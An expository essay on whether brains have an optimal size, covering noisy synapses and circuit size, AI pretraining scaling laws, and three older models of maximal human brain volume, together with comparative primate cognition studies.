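Recordings from whales and dolphins show that the hemispheres of a large brain need not be synchronized. These animals spend 70 to 90% of their sleep with slow waves in only one hemisphere. Their relatively small corpus callosum might contribute, because slow waves are largely independent on the two sides in mice born without a callosum and in cats after surgeons cut it. But fur seals, whose callosum is not unusually small, also sleep this way in water and show slow waves in both hemispheres when they sleep on land. One-sided sleep may therefore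 be an adaptation to life in water, perhaps for breathing or watching for danger, rather than a failure to synchronize a large brain.

New equipment could make large animals easier to study. Fernández-Sánchez, Barros-García and Garzón (2026), in *Non-invasive wireless electroencephalographic recording of the sleep–wake cycle*, recorded brain activity without surgery in two giant tortoises, two penguins and two aardvarks. They found the familiar frequency bands in all three species. A similar device might work on an elephant, but it would need more than the two electrodes used in this study to measure how well signals stay coordinated across the brain.

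## Noisy synapses and the best circuit size for learning

Wiring and delay limit a brain because its neurons are spread out in space. A separate argument for an optimal size would hold even if wires took up no room and signals arrived instantly. Extra synapses can make a task easier to learn, but synapses also change at random, and the total random change grows with their number. Raman and O'Leary argued that beyond a certain size the random change outweighs the benefit (*Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, 2018; journal version with Rotondo as third author, 2019).

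Real synapses are unstable. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* cites early imaging studies of the neocortex in which the turnover of dendritic spines ranged from 4% a month to 40% in eight days. In one part of the hippocampus, spines lasted one to two weeks on average. The surgery needed for imaging may explain some of this turnover, because spines appear more stable when imaged with less intrusive methods. But *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) points out that most of the change continues even without learning.

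### Useful, misdirected and random changes

Learning in a circuit is like moving downhill on a landscape. Height is the error the circuit makes on a task, and each synapse's strength, or weight, is a separate horizontal direction. The circuit gets feedback only once per interval of length T, so between updates it keeps moving based on an old estimate of the slope.

Raman and O'Leary split the change in weights into a useful part (γ1), which points straight downhill, a misdirected part (γ2) and a noise part (γ3). The misdirected part comes from inaccurate or outdated feedback and from learning other tasks. The noise part comes from molecular fluctuations that are independent at each synapse. For a circuit with N synapses, the squared rate of change is:

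γ1² + γ2² + γ3² × N/T

The noise term grows with N because every synapse adds its own fluctuations. It shrinks with T because random fluctuations partly cancel over time, while the other two parts keep going in the same direction until the next feedback.

The argument depends on defining γ1 and γ2 for the whole circuit, and keeping them fixed as it grows, while defining γ3 for a single synapse. If a larger circuit also made proportionally more misdirected changes, for instance because feedback became harder to assign to the right synapses, extra synapses might not help.

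### Where the optimum comes from

A simplified calculation shows how the two effects compete. A step straight downhill lowers the error in proportion to the slope. A random step is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so the effect of the slope averages out to zero. But near a good solution the error surface curves upward, so random steps raise the error on average, in proportion to their squared length.

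Suppose that each added synapse affects the task as strongly as the existing ones. The overall slope then grows as √N, while the average curvature in a random direction stays the same. If the useful changes don't overshoot, the harm from random steps for each unit of progress is proportional to:

(γ2² × T + γ3² × N) / √N

Without synaptic noise, γ3 is zero and the harm keeps falling as the circuit grows. With noise, the harm falls and then rises, and it is lowest when the misdirected and noise parts are equal:

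N_opt = T × γ2² / γ3²

The table uses values from one of Raman and O'Leary's simulations (T = 1, γ2 = 1.5 and γ3 = 0.05), with harm set to 1 at the optimum.

| Synapses | Harm without synaptic noise | Harm with synaptic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 225 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3,600 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 8,100 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

In this version the optimum is shallow, since a circuit four times the best size does only 25% more harm than the best one. Halving the noise at each synapse makes the best circuit four times as large. A more accurate learning rule makes the best circuit smaller, because the extra synapses have fewer mistakes to dilute.

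Raman and O'Leary's own formula, for networks with layers of neurons between input and output, is:

N_opt ≈ (T × γ2 / γ3²) × √[(1 + γ1² × N₀ / (γ2² × N_opt)) × (γ1² + γ2²)]

Here N₀ is the number of synapses in the network that defines the task, and it represents the task's complexity. N_opt appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved for it. When misdirected changes are much larger than useful ones, the formula reduces to the simpler one above, and task complexity hardly affects the best size. When useful changes dominate, multiplying N₀ by eight only doubles the best size.

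The derivation in the 2018 preprint mistakenly multiplies by the squared size of the synaptic change twice. With that corrected, and if total curvature stays proportional to the slope as the preprint assumes, the harm from noise does not depend on N, so there is no optimum. There is an optimum if total curvature grows faster than the slope, as in the simplified calculation. The general claim therefore depends on how the added synapses affect the task, and the simulations are better evidence for it than the algebra.

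### Students learning from a teacher

For the simulations, Raman and O'Leary created a "teacher" network with random, fixed weights and trained "student" networks to reproduce its outputs for 1,000 inputs. The smallest student had the same layout as the teacher. Larger students had extra neurons in the middle layers, added so that every student started with the same outputs and error. All the students could in principle learn the task perfectly, so the extra neurons were redundant.

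The first experiment compared students of three sizes and averaged the final error over 12 runs of 1,000 training cycles. All the students learned from equally inaccurate feedback. Without synaptic noise, larger students learned faster and had less final error. When each synapse also fluctuated slightly on its own, extra neurons helped only up to a point, beyond which learning slowed and the final error rose.

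In a second set of simulations, the networks had 10 inputs, 10 outputs and a single middle layer of 5 to 120 neurons. Raman and O'Leary report that the results matched their formula. For the three noise levels they used, it predicts best sizes of about 2,500, 1,400 and 900 synapses, or roughly 125, 70 and 45 middle neurons. The prediction for the lowest noise is just above the largest network they trained, so that case can't show whether error rises past the optimum. All these networks were also tiny, with at most about 2,400 synapses, fewer than a typical neuron in the human cortex has.

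### From one circuit to a whole brain

The optimal size is for one circuit learning one task. A larger brain could contain more circuits of the best size and learn more tasks without performing worse on any of them. Raman and O'Leary still suggest that the need to learn with unreliable synapses may constrain overall brain size. Medical Xpress' *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?* (2019) quotes a more careful version of the claim, in which the "sweet spot" is a circuit size that suits a particular task.

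The theory would limit the whole brain only if larger brains had to use more synapses for each task. That seems unlikely for a neocortex that grows by adding modules. It is more plausible for the hippocampus, if it works as one large module, as Buzsáki and colleagues proposed.

Raman and O'Leary suggest that their result may explain why some developmental disorders combine learning difficulties with unusually dense connections in the cortex. They also point out that neurons often make several synapses onto the same cell, as expected if redundancy helps learning. Both observations fit the theory but could have other explanations. A proper test, which Raman and O'Leary left for future work, would measure synaptic noise in different nervous systems and check whether circuits with quieter synapses are larger. Without such measurements, nobody can tell whether any real circuit is near its best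 size.

In 2021, Raman and O'Leary studied how much corrective change a circuit needs to keep what it has learned despite this noise. They found that the corrections should be no larger than the fluctuations, and often smaller, largely regardless of the circuit's design. This helps explain how memories survive in unstable synapses, but it does not remove the drawback of having more of them.

Practice may also reduce the damage from synaptic noise. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes a simulated mouse olfactory cortex in which random synaptic changes slowly altered the neurons' responses to odors. More frequent exposure to an odor slowed this drift, because learning pushed the synapses back toward a stable set of responses. A circuit in regular use might therefore tolerate more synapses than one that rarely gets feedback.

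*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) shows that learning from one example at a time can produce drift even in a network with no synaptic noise. Synaptic noise spreads the weights equally in all directions, while noise from learning generally favors some directions over others. Estimating γ3 from changes in neural activity would require separating the two.

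Noise in a circuit need not lead to a best size. *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* reports simulated networks of spiking neurons that became more accurate and robust as neurons were added, in tests that included noise, signal delays and missing connections. This does not contradict Raman and O'Leary's result, because these networks learned to represent an incoming signal, not to copy a teacher.

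### Artificial networks and scaling laws

A weight stored in a computer stays the same until the training program changes it, so γ3 is effectively zero. The theory therefore gives no best size for an artificial network, even though training still makes misdirected changes because each step estimates the slope from a small sample of the data. Large training runs have other overheads, such as communication between chips, but these don't make the stored weights less reliable.

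Artificial networks do show diminishing returns. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and researchers measure their remaining prediction error as "loss". In the best-known result, described on the podcast CoRecursive, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters (mostly weights). The exponent for parameters was about 0.076, so doubling them cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many, even with enough data and computing power. Under this power law, each added parameter helps less than the last, but adding more never raises the loss.

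In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

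According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The decline has recently become much steeper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Under a power law, the drops would have become smaller each year if models had simply grown at a steady rate.

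OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so the speedup does not mean that returns to size have stopped diminishing. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would come closer to measuring returns to scale. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small.

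Better methods and data also lower the loss without enlarging the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the proportions may differ at that scale.

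Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models that have roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has a score of 149, and much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

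A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token by only seven percentage points, yet models went from GPT-4's level to new results in mathematics, partly through better training after pretraining. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The scaling laws therefore establish diminishing returns for prediction error, but not for the range or difficulty of the tasks a larger network can do.

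## Estimates of an optimal or maximal brain size

The theory of noisy synapses gives a best size for a single circuit, but three older models give one for the whole brain. They start from different problems: the growth of white matter, the time signals take, and the folding of the cortex. All three put the best size at two to three times the human volume of about 1,400 cubic centimeters.

### Hofman's calculation of the space left over

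Hofman (2001), in *Brain evolution in hominids*, argued that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and repeated the claim in a later handbook chapter. The calculation behind it, which Hofman set out again in 2014, starts from the finding that in monkeys, apes and humans, the volumes of neocortical gray and white matter each follow a straight line against brain volume on a logarithmic graph. Hofman extends both lines to larger brains and subtracts the predicted volumes from total brain volume, which leaves the space for the rest of the brain, mainly the cerebellum, the brainstem and the structures deep beneath the cortex.

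The exponents are 0.985 for gray matter and 1.241 for white matter. Hofman's remainder peaks at 366 cubic centimeters in a brain of 3,575, and these two numbers are enough to work out the multipliers. With V as brain volume in cubic centimeters:

gray ≈ 0.503 × V^0.985

white ≈ 0.063 × V^1.241

remainder = V − gray − white

| Brain volume (cubic centimeters) | Gray matter | White matter | Remainder | Remainder as share of brain |
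|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a macaque) | 47 | 19 | 34 | 34% |
| 400 (a chimpanzee) | 184 | 107 | 109 | 27% |
| 1,400 (a human) | 632 | 505 | 263 | 19% |
| 2,800 | 1,251 | 1,195 | 354 | 13% |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 2,214 | 2,453 | 333 | 7% |
| 8,700 | 3,821 | 4,878 | About 0 | 0% |

The last row matches Hofman's ceiling of about 8,750 cubic centimeters, the size at which the neocortex would fill the whole brain. The human row is also close to the real value, since about 250 cubic centimeters remain for the rest of the brain if the cortex and its white matter take up 82% of it.

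The remainder peaks because white matter accounts for a growing share of each increase in brain size. When a human-sized brain grows by one cubic centimeter, gray matter accounts for 0.44 of it and white matter for 0.45, which leaves 0.11 for everything else. At 3,575 cubic centimeters, gray matter's share is still 0.44 but white matter's is 0.56, so nothing is left. Beyond that size, the neocortex grows by more than the whole brain does, so the rest has to shrink.

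The quantity that peaks is therefore the volume of tissue outside the neocortex. The neocortex keeps growing and gaining neurons up to the ceiling. Hofman treats the peak as the maximum of processing capacity because beyond it a larger neocortex would have to work with a shrinking remainder, which might weaken the brain's ability to integrate signals. But the calculation has no term for integration, speed or ability. Hofman's estimate that modern humans are at about two thirds of the maximum refers to the volume of this remainder (the formulas give 72%), not to intelligence.

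The parts of the brain outside the neocortex may matter too. Hofman cites evidence that the cerebellum works with the association areas of the cortex in thought and emotion, and that neuron numbers in the cerebellum and cortex rise together across species. This link also makes the extrapolation doubtful. Hofman reports that the cerebellum takes up 10 to 15% of the brain in different orders of mammals, but at the supposed peak, everything outside the neocortex would make up only 10%. If the cerebellum keeps its usual share, at least one of the fitted lines has to bend near that size, and the peak then moves or disappears.

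### How far the peak moves when the lines change

The remainder is a small difference between large volumes, so small errors in the fitted lines can change it substantially. At the peak, a 5% error in white matter volume is 81 cubic centimeters, or 22% of the remainder.

Hofman gives the white matter exponent an uncertainty of ±0.020. A simple test is to tilt the line by that amount around a point inside the range of living primates, and then find the new peak. At 300 cubic centimeters, between a macaque's brain and a chimpanzee's, the original line gives 75 cubic centimeters of white matter. With b as the new exponent, the tilted line is:

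white ≈ 75 × (V/300)^b

The remainder peaks where gray and white matter together take the whole of each addition:

0.985 × (gray/V) + b × (white/V) = 1

With b = 1.261, the peak is at about 2,750 cubic centimeters, where gray matter is 44.7% of the brain and white matter is 44.4% (0.985 × 0.447 + 1.261 × 0.444 = 1.00). With b = 1.221, the peak is at about 4,900 cubic centimeters.

| White matter exponent | White matter in a human-sized brain | Peak of the remainder (cubic centimeters) | Peak relative to the human brain | Remainder reaches zero |
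|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.221 | 35% | 4,900 | 3.5 times | 12,000 |
| 1.241 (Hofman) | 36% | 3,575 | 2.6 times | 8,700 |
| 1.261 | 37% | 2,750 | 2.0 times | 6,600 |

The three lines are almost impossible to tell apart in living primates because they differ by only two percentage points even in humans. The lowest exponent gives the 35% that Hofman reports for the human brain and puts the peak at the largest brain size.

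Other reasonable changes move the peak by a similar amount or more. Changing the slope of the gray matter line by its uncertainty of ±0.009 moves the peak to about 3,200 or 4,000 cubic centimeters. Pivoting the white matter line at a brain volume of 100 cubic centimeters instead of 300 widens the range to 2,500–5,400. If white matter grows as gray matter to the power 1.18, as Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found in nonhuman primates, the peak moves to about 20,000 cubic centimeters, or 14 times the size of the present human brain. With that line, white matter would still make up 32% of the human brain, only slightly below the measured share.

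Another of Hofman's figures puts the peak at a smaller brain size. The formulas above give about 1,300 cubic centimeters of white matter in a brain of 3,000, but Hofman elsewhere predicts 1,470 for a brain of that size. With the larger number and the same exponents, the remainder peaks at a brain volume of about 2,100 cubic centimeters, only 1.5 times the human volume. The two numbers may cover slightly different tissue. If the larger one includes white matter outside the neocortex, for example, it doesn't belong in the subtraction.

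Whether there is a peak depends on the curve used for white matter. De Lussanet fitted the data from Zhang and Sejnowski's 59 mammals with a formula in which white matter's share of the cerebrum levels off at half. It fits about as well as their power law, with an R² of 0.995 against 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit). In that formula, white matter can never exceed gray matter. Since gray matter is about 45% of a human-sized brain on Hofman's line, and slightly less in larger ones, the two tissues together could never take up much more than 90% of the brain. The remainder would keep growing with the brain and never peak. Hofman's peak lies almost exactly where white matter overtakes gray matter, so it depends on a part of the curve that de Lussanet's formula rules out.

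Even if Hofman's lines are exactly right, the peak is broad. The remainder is within 10% of its maximum in any brain from about 2,200 to 5,100 cubic centimeters. If the remainder determined processing capacity, all brains in this range would perform almost equally well, even though the largest has more than twice the volume of the smallest.

### Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's trade-off between steps and distance

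In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick base their calculation on time rather than tissue. They treat the brain as a control system that has to compare each incoming signal with as many stored memories as possible, as quickly as possible, and they count every synapse as one memory element. They define intelligence as depending on how much memory the brain can consult per unit of time and how much information the senses deliver.

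Suppose that there are M memory elements and that each connects to I others. The number of steps a signal needs to reach any element, and the number of paths the brain has to contain, are:

P = log M / log I

N = I × M / 2

The first formula is the path-length formula for a random network, applied to synapses instead of neurons. A higher I reduces the number of steps, and so the time signals spend at synapses, but it also adds paths, which take up space. If volume grows in proportion to the number of paths, the brain's width and the time a signal needs to cross it both grow as the cube root of I.

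Cochrane and colleagues worked out three cases, with 10^15 synapses, 2 milliseconds for each step and a conduction speed of 10 meters per second. Their normal brain has an I of 10,000. In the binary brain each element has only two links, and in the fully connected brain every element links to every other. The diameters they print for the last two do not follow from their cube-root rule, so the table gives both the printed diameters and those calculated from the rule.

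| Brain | Links per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Printed diameter | Diameter by the cube-root rule | Crossing time by the cube-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 8 milliseconds | 10 centimeters | 10 centimeters | 10 milliseconds |
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 100 milliseconds | 1.25 centimeters | 0.58 centimeters | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Fully connected | 10^15 | 1 | 2 milliseconds | 100 meters | 464 meters | 46 seconds |

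The binary brain has 2/10,000 as many paths as the normal one. The cube root of that is 0.058, so its diameter is 0.58 centimeters instead of 10. The fully connected brain has 10^11 times as many paths as the normal one, so it is about 4,640 times as wide. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion from the three cases, which is that signals spend almost all their time at synapses in the binary brain and traveling between neurons in the fully connected one, while a brain in between is much faster than either.

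Cochrane and colleagues argue that a brain is well matched when signals spend equal time at synapses and on axons, which is roughly true of their normal brain. They conclude that neurons have about 10,000 links because this number suits the speed of axons and synapses, and that intelligence doesn't require any particular number. But equal times are not the same as the shortest total time. By their formulas, the total in milliseconds is:

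T = 2 × P + 10 × (I / 10,000)^(1/3)

| Links per element | Diameter | Time at synapses | Crossing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 centimeters | 15 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds | 17.2 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 4.6 centimeters | 10 milliseconds | 4.6 milliseconds | 14.6 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 10 centimeters | 7.5 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| 100,000 | 21.5 centimeters | 6 milliseconds | 21.5 milliseconds | 27.5 milliseconds |

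The total is shortest near 1,000 links, where the brain has about a tenth of its normal volume. By these formulas alone, the optimal brain is therefore smaller than normal. The formulas also hold the number of synapses constant, so a larger brain in this model has more wiring but no more memory.

Cochrane and colleagues estimated the best brain size in a further calculation that also varied the speed of the axons. They plotted the information a brain can process per unit of time for 2 to 100,000 links per element and conduction speeds of 1 to 400 meters per second. The best brain had about twice the present human volume. The human brain performed about 20 to 30% below it, so doubling the volume would raise performance by roughly 25 to 43%.

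They also describe a broad plateau around the best size and argue that it makes the conclusions safe against fairly large errors in the inputs. This argument works well for how much performance a brain could gain, because performance changes little across the plateau, but poorly for the best size, because a small error can move the peak of a flat curve a long way.

Some of the inputs are far from measured values. The model brain is a sphere 10 centimeters across, which holds about 520 cubic centimeters, while a sphere with the volume of a human brain is almost 14 centimeters across. Doubling the model brain's volume gives about 1,050 cubic centimeters, less than the volume of a real human brain. The estimate reaches 2,800 cubic centimeters only by doubling the real volume. The assumed conduction speed of 10 meters per second is also higher than the 3 to 6 meters per second that van Blooijs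 and colleagues measured on long human fibers. At 5 meters per second, a signal needs 28 milliseconds to travel 14 centimeters, more than three times the 8 milliseconds it would spend at synapses. By the rule that the two times should match, the human brain would already be too large.

### Thicker axons, blood vessels and heat

Cochrane and colleagues separately estimated how much faster a brain could work if its axons were thicker. Doubling signal speed takes four times the volume, which makes the brain about 1.6 times as wide. Signals then travel twice as fast over 1.6 times the distance, so the brain works about 25% faster. The estimate leaves out the extra space axons need because they are longer in a wider brain. In a brain made entirely of long axons, that extra length cancels the whole gain, as the derivation from Wen and Chklovskii's formulas showed.

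They reduce the gain further, to 15%, because a larger brain needs relatively more room for blood vessels. They seem to overstate this effect. They assume that doubling the size of the brain raises the vessels' share of it from 7 to 14%, and their later figures suggest that by size they mean volume. But in their derivation, the share doubles only when the brain's diameter doubles, which takes eight times the volume. Doubling the volume would raise the share to about 9%.

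In this model, blood vessels eventually crowd out other tissue as the brain grows. At eight times the brain's present diameter, they would fill about half the space, though the brain would still have about 250 times as much processing tissue as it has now. Cochrane and colleagues call this crowding the dominant thermal limit because blood carries away most of the brain's heat. They expect heat itself to be no obstacle until the brain is at least ten times as wide as it is today.

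They assumed that the human brain produces about 50 watts, while Hofman gives 15, so their calculation is more likely to exaggerate the problem than understate it. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009) also suggests that cooling works well in large brains. It calculates that tissue deep in the brain is only 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the incoming blood in every mammal it covers except the mouse.

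### How close humans are to the maximum

Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its absolute maximum, beyond which people would "suffer anatomical and/or mental deficiencies". Whether the 10 to 20% refers to size or performance, it is hard to reconcile with their own plot, in which the best volume is about twice the present one and humans perform 20 to 30% below the best. The paper's opening summary instead puts the maximum effective diameter at around 10 to 20 centimeters, a range that covers an eightfold difference in volume.

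Drawbacks of size that the plot leaves out could explain part of the gap. The paper warns that a much larger brain would suffer "immense inertial shock problems" when the head starts or stops suddenly, but it ranks inertial shock as the least important of the limits it lists and doesn't calculate it. Its comparisons with real brains are brief. It cites the size and structure of whale and dolphin brains as a sign that humans are near the limit, but gives no measurements. It also notes that Neanderthals had brains up to 20% larger than ours and died out, though their extinction could have had many other causes.

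### Prothero and Sundsten's limit from folding

Prothero and Sundsten (1984), whose model Hofman describes, derived a limit on brain size from a drawback of folding, which is that fibers have to leave a fold through its base. They called this opening the gyral "window" (gyri are the ridges between the grooves of the cortex). If gyri get narrower as a brain grows, the gray matter on their two sides leaves less room for white matter in between.

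In their model, the total area of the windows grows with brain size up to 2,800 cubic centimeters and then declines. Hofman expects the decline to reduce integration and slow responses. As in Hofman's own model, the quantity that peaks is anatomical, and its link to ability is an additional assumption.

de Lussanet argues that the limit comes from the simplified shape Prothero and Sundsten chose. They represented the cerebrum as a cube of white matter covered with identical ridges, separated by grooves of equal depth. When such a cube gets large enough, no white matter fits inside the ridges. In a real brain, neighboring grooves differ greatly in depth, so de Lussanet doubts that the problem would arise.

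Measurements of gyri also count against the model. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between Gyral Size, Brain Size, and Head Impact Risk*, measured gyri in brain images from a wide range of mammals and found little relation between gyral width and brain size, especially among larger species. They cite an earlier primate study by Heuer and colleagues, which found that folds were about 12 millimeters wide regardless of brain size. In a species whose cortex averages 2.8 millimeters thick, the two layers of cortex in a fold that wide would leave about 6 millimeters for white matter.

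Zhang and Zhang's measurements are rough, because many species had only one specimen and the scale bars and image quality varied. But gyral widths ranged from 4 to 15 millimeters and were only weakly related to brain size. Goats and bottlenose dolphins, for instance, have narrow gyri, while bowhead whales have wide ones. Zhang and Zhang's suggestion that narrow gyri protect animals that often hit their heads is speculative. The weak relation with brain size matters because the windows close only if gyri keep getting narrower as brains grow.

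A milder version of the problem remains. If gyri keep their width, the total area of the windows should grow roughly in proportion to the brain's outer surface, or as volume to the power 2/3. The area of the folded cortex grows faster, with exponents of about 0.9 in the studies that Zhang and Zhang cite. Doubling a brain's volume would then increase the window area by 59% and the cortical area by 87%, so each square centimeter of window would have to serve about 18% more cortex. The connections would become more crowded as the brain grew, but the total window area would never shrink.

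Some mammals exceed the limit. De Lussanet puts an elephant's cerebrum at up to 2,500 cubic centimeters and a sperm whale's at around 4,000. These brains show that a folded cortex can work on that scale, but they don't refute the idea of an optimal size, because evolution could favor a large brain for other reasons even if it is less efficient.

### Whether the estimates support one another

The table compares the estimates, taking the present human brain as 1,400 cubic centimeters.

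| Estimate | What peaks or runs out | What stays fixed as the brain grows | Result | Relative to the human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman, best size | Volume outside the neocortex | Growth rates of gray and white matter in primates | 3,575 cubic centimeters | 2.6 times |
| Hofman, ceiling | The same volume, which reaches zero | The same growth rates | 8,750 cubic centimeters | 6.3 times |
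| Cochrane and colleagues, best size | Information processed per unit of time | Number of synapses and time per synapse | About 2,800 cubic centimeters | 2 times |
| Prothero and Sundsten | Total area of the gyral windows | A cube covered with identical folds | 2,800 cubic centimeters | 2 times |
| Cochrane and colleagues, blood supply | Space not filled by blood vessels | Speed of the blood and branching of the vessels | About 250 times the present processing volume | 250 times |

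The three best sizes differ by less than 30%, but their agreement is probably mostly a coincidence rather than strong support for a limit in that region. Each model could easily have given a very different answer. Moderate changes to Hofman's inputs give peaks anywhere from 2,100 to 20,000 cubic centimeters, and a different curve through similar data gives no peak. With more realistic distances and speeds, Cochrane and colleagues' matching rule gives a best size smaller than the human brain. Prothero and Sundsten's peak disappears if gyri keep their width.

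The models are also not fully independent. Hofman's estimate and Prothero and Sundsten's both extend trends in the shape of the mammalian cortex, so both fail if those trends change in very large brains. Cochrane and colleagues do not compare species, which makes their estimate the most independent of the three. But they chose the width and number of links of their normal brain to resemble a human one, and then measured every other design against it. An answer close to the present size is therefore less surprising than it would be if their model had not started from a human brain.

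The earlier calculation of conduction delay produced a similar number for a different reason. In that calculation, delays could no longer be held constant once the number of neurons reached 2.5 times its present value. This figure is simply 1 divided by white matter's present share of 40%, so a share of 35% would give 2.9 instead. It is also not an optimal size, because a brain with slightly longer delays could still perform better than a smaller one.

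The models agree more convincingly that some burden of connecting the brain grows faster than the brain itself than they do on an optimal size. In the two models with a calculable peak or plateau, the estimated values change slowly near it. This fits the law of diminishing returns that Laughlin described to Scientific American better than it fits a sharp limit at a particular size.

Even taken at face value, all three estimates allow the human brain to at least double in volume before it passes its best size. Hofman's claim that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence therefore holds only if the extra volume would add little. Only Cochrane and colleagues quantify the gain, at 25 to 43% more information processed per unit of time. That could be a small or a large improvement in intelligence, depending on how ability changes with processing speed.

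## What comparisons of animals and people show about returns to brain size

Measuring how much ability changes with brain size requires behavioral data, which none of the three size models uses. Comparisons between species or between people might show whether performance flattens as the models predict.

A straight line on a graph of scores against brain size can show steeply diminishing returns to volume if the size axis is logarithmic. Researchers who compare species usually plot the logarithm of brain size because the largest brains are hundreds of times the size of the smallest. On such a graph, a straight rising line means that each doubling of brain size adds the same amount to the score. Growing from 10 to 20 cubic centimeters then helps as much as growing from 1,400 to 2,800, so each added cubic centimeter helps the small brain 140 times as much.

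The scale used for scores is a harder problem. If the score is the percentage of correct choices, species that nearly always succeed have little room to improve, so the curve flattens even if ability keeps growing. Stretching the top of the scale would straighten the curve, but no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can turn a fall into a rise. A measured peak would therefore be much stronger evidence of diminishing returns than flattening, though finding one requires testing species with brains larger than the size that scores best.

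### Brain size and ability among primates

Primates with larger brains generally do better on cognitive tasks. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues showed that some primates consistently outperform others across a wide range of these tasks, and gave each a score for general ability. In 2007, they tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex predicted it well, while measures that corrected for body size did not.

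The usual correction for body size is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that EQ ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although gorillas have greater cognitive abilities. A milder correction may work better. *A farewell to EQ*, a 2021 preprint, compares males and females of the same species to estimate how much extra brain mass a larger body needs. It finds that this need grows only as body mass to the power 0.27, and that the resulting measure fits primate test results better than EQ.

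These studies rank measures of size but don't establish what causes the relationship. *Whatever you want*, a 2019 study of inconsistent results in this field, reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Larger animals also tend to live longer, and Carel van Schaik, one of Deaner's co-authors, suggested that this gives them more time to benefit from flexible behavior. Deaner thought some correction for body size was probably needed after all, partly because elephants and whales have larger brains than ours, "yet it's hard for us to imagine that they are smarter than we are."

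MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on the same two tasks instead of combining separate experiments. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks. In the first, called A-not-B, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one without bumping into it. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

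The dispute is partly about what the tasks measure. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes stopping a movement, which is relatively easy, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The cylinder task requires only stopping a movement, and Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that birds do as well on it as primates with much larger brains. Performance on this task could level off as brain size increases because the task is too easy to separate the best performers.

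A second dispute is about which animals the result covers. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, notes that MacLean and colleagues found a significant relationship between brain size and performance on the A-not-B task among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). These p-values measure how easily chance could explain the data, not how steeply performance rises with brain size. The reanalysis also found that only monkeys and apes chose correctly more often than chance. But it had 14 species of monkeys and apes, six of other primates and three of birds, so it could easily have missed a modest ability in the smaller groups.

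Results outside primates are mixed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, calls the link between brain size and cognition highly controversial. It cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a problem, and another in which larger-brained dog breeds were better at holding back an action.

These comparisons of primates cannot identify a best brain size, because every nonhuman primate has a much smaller brain than ours. We would expect performance to rise from lemurs to apes whether it peaks at a brain size of 3,500 cubic centimeters or never peaks.

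### Elephants and whales

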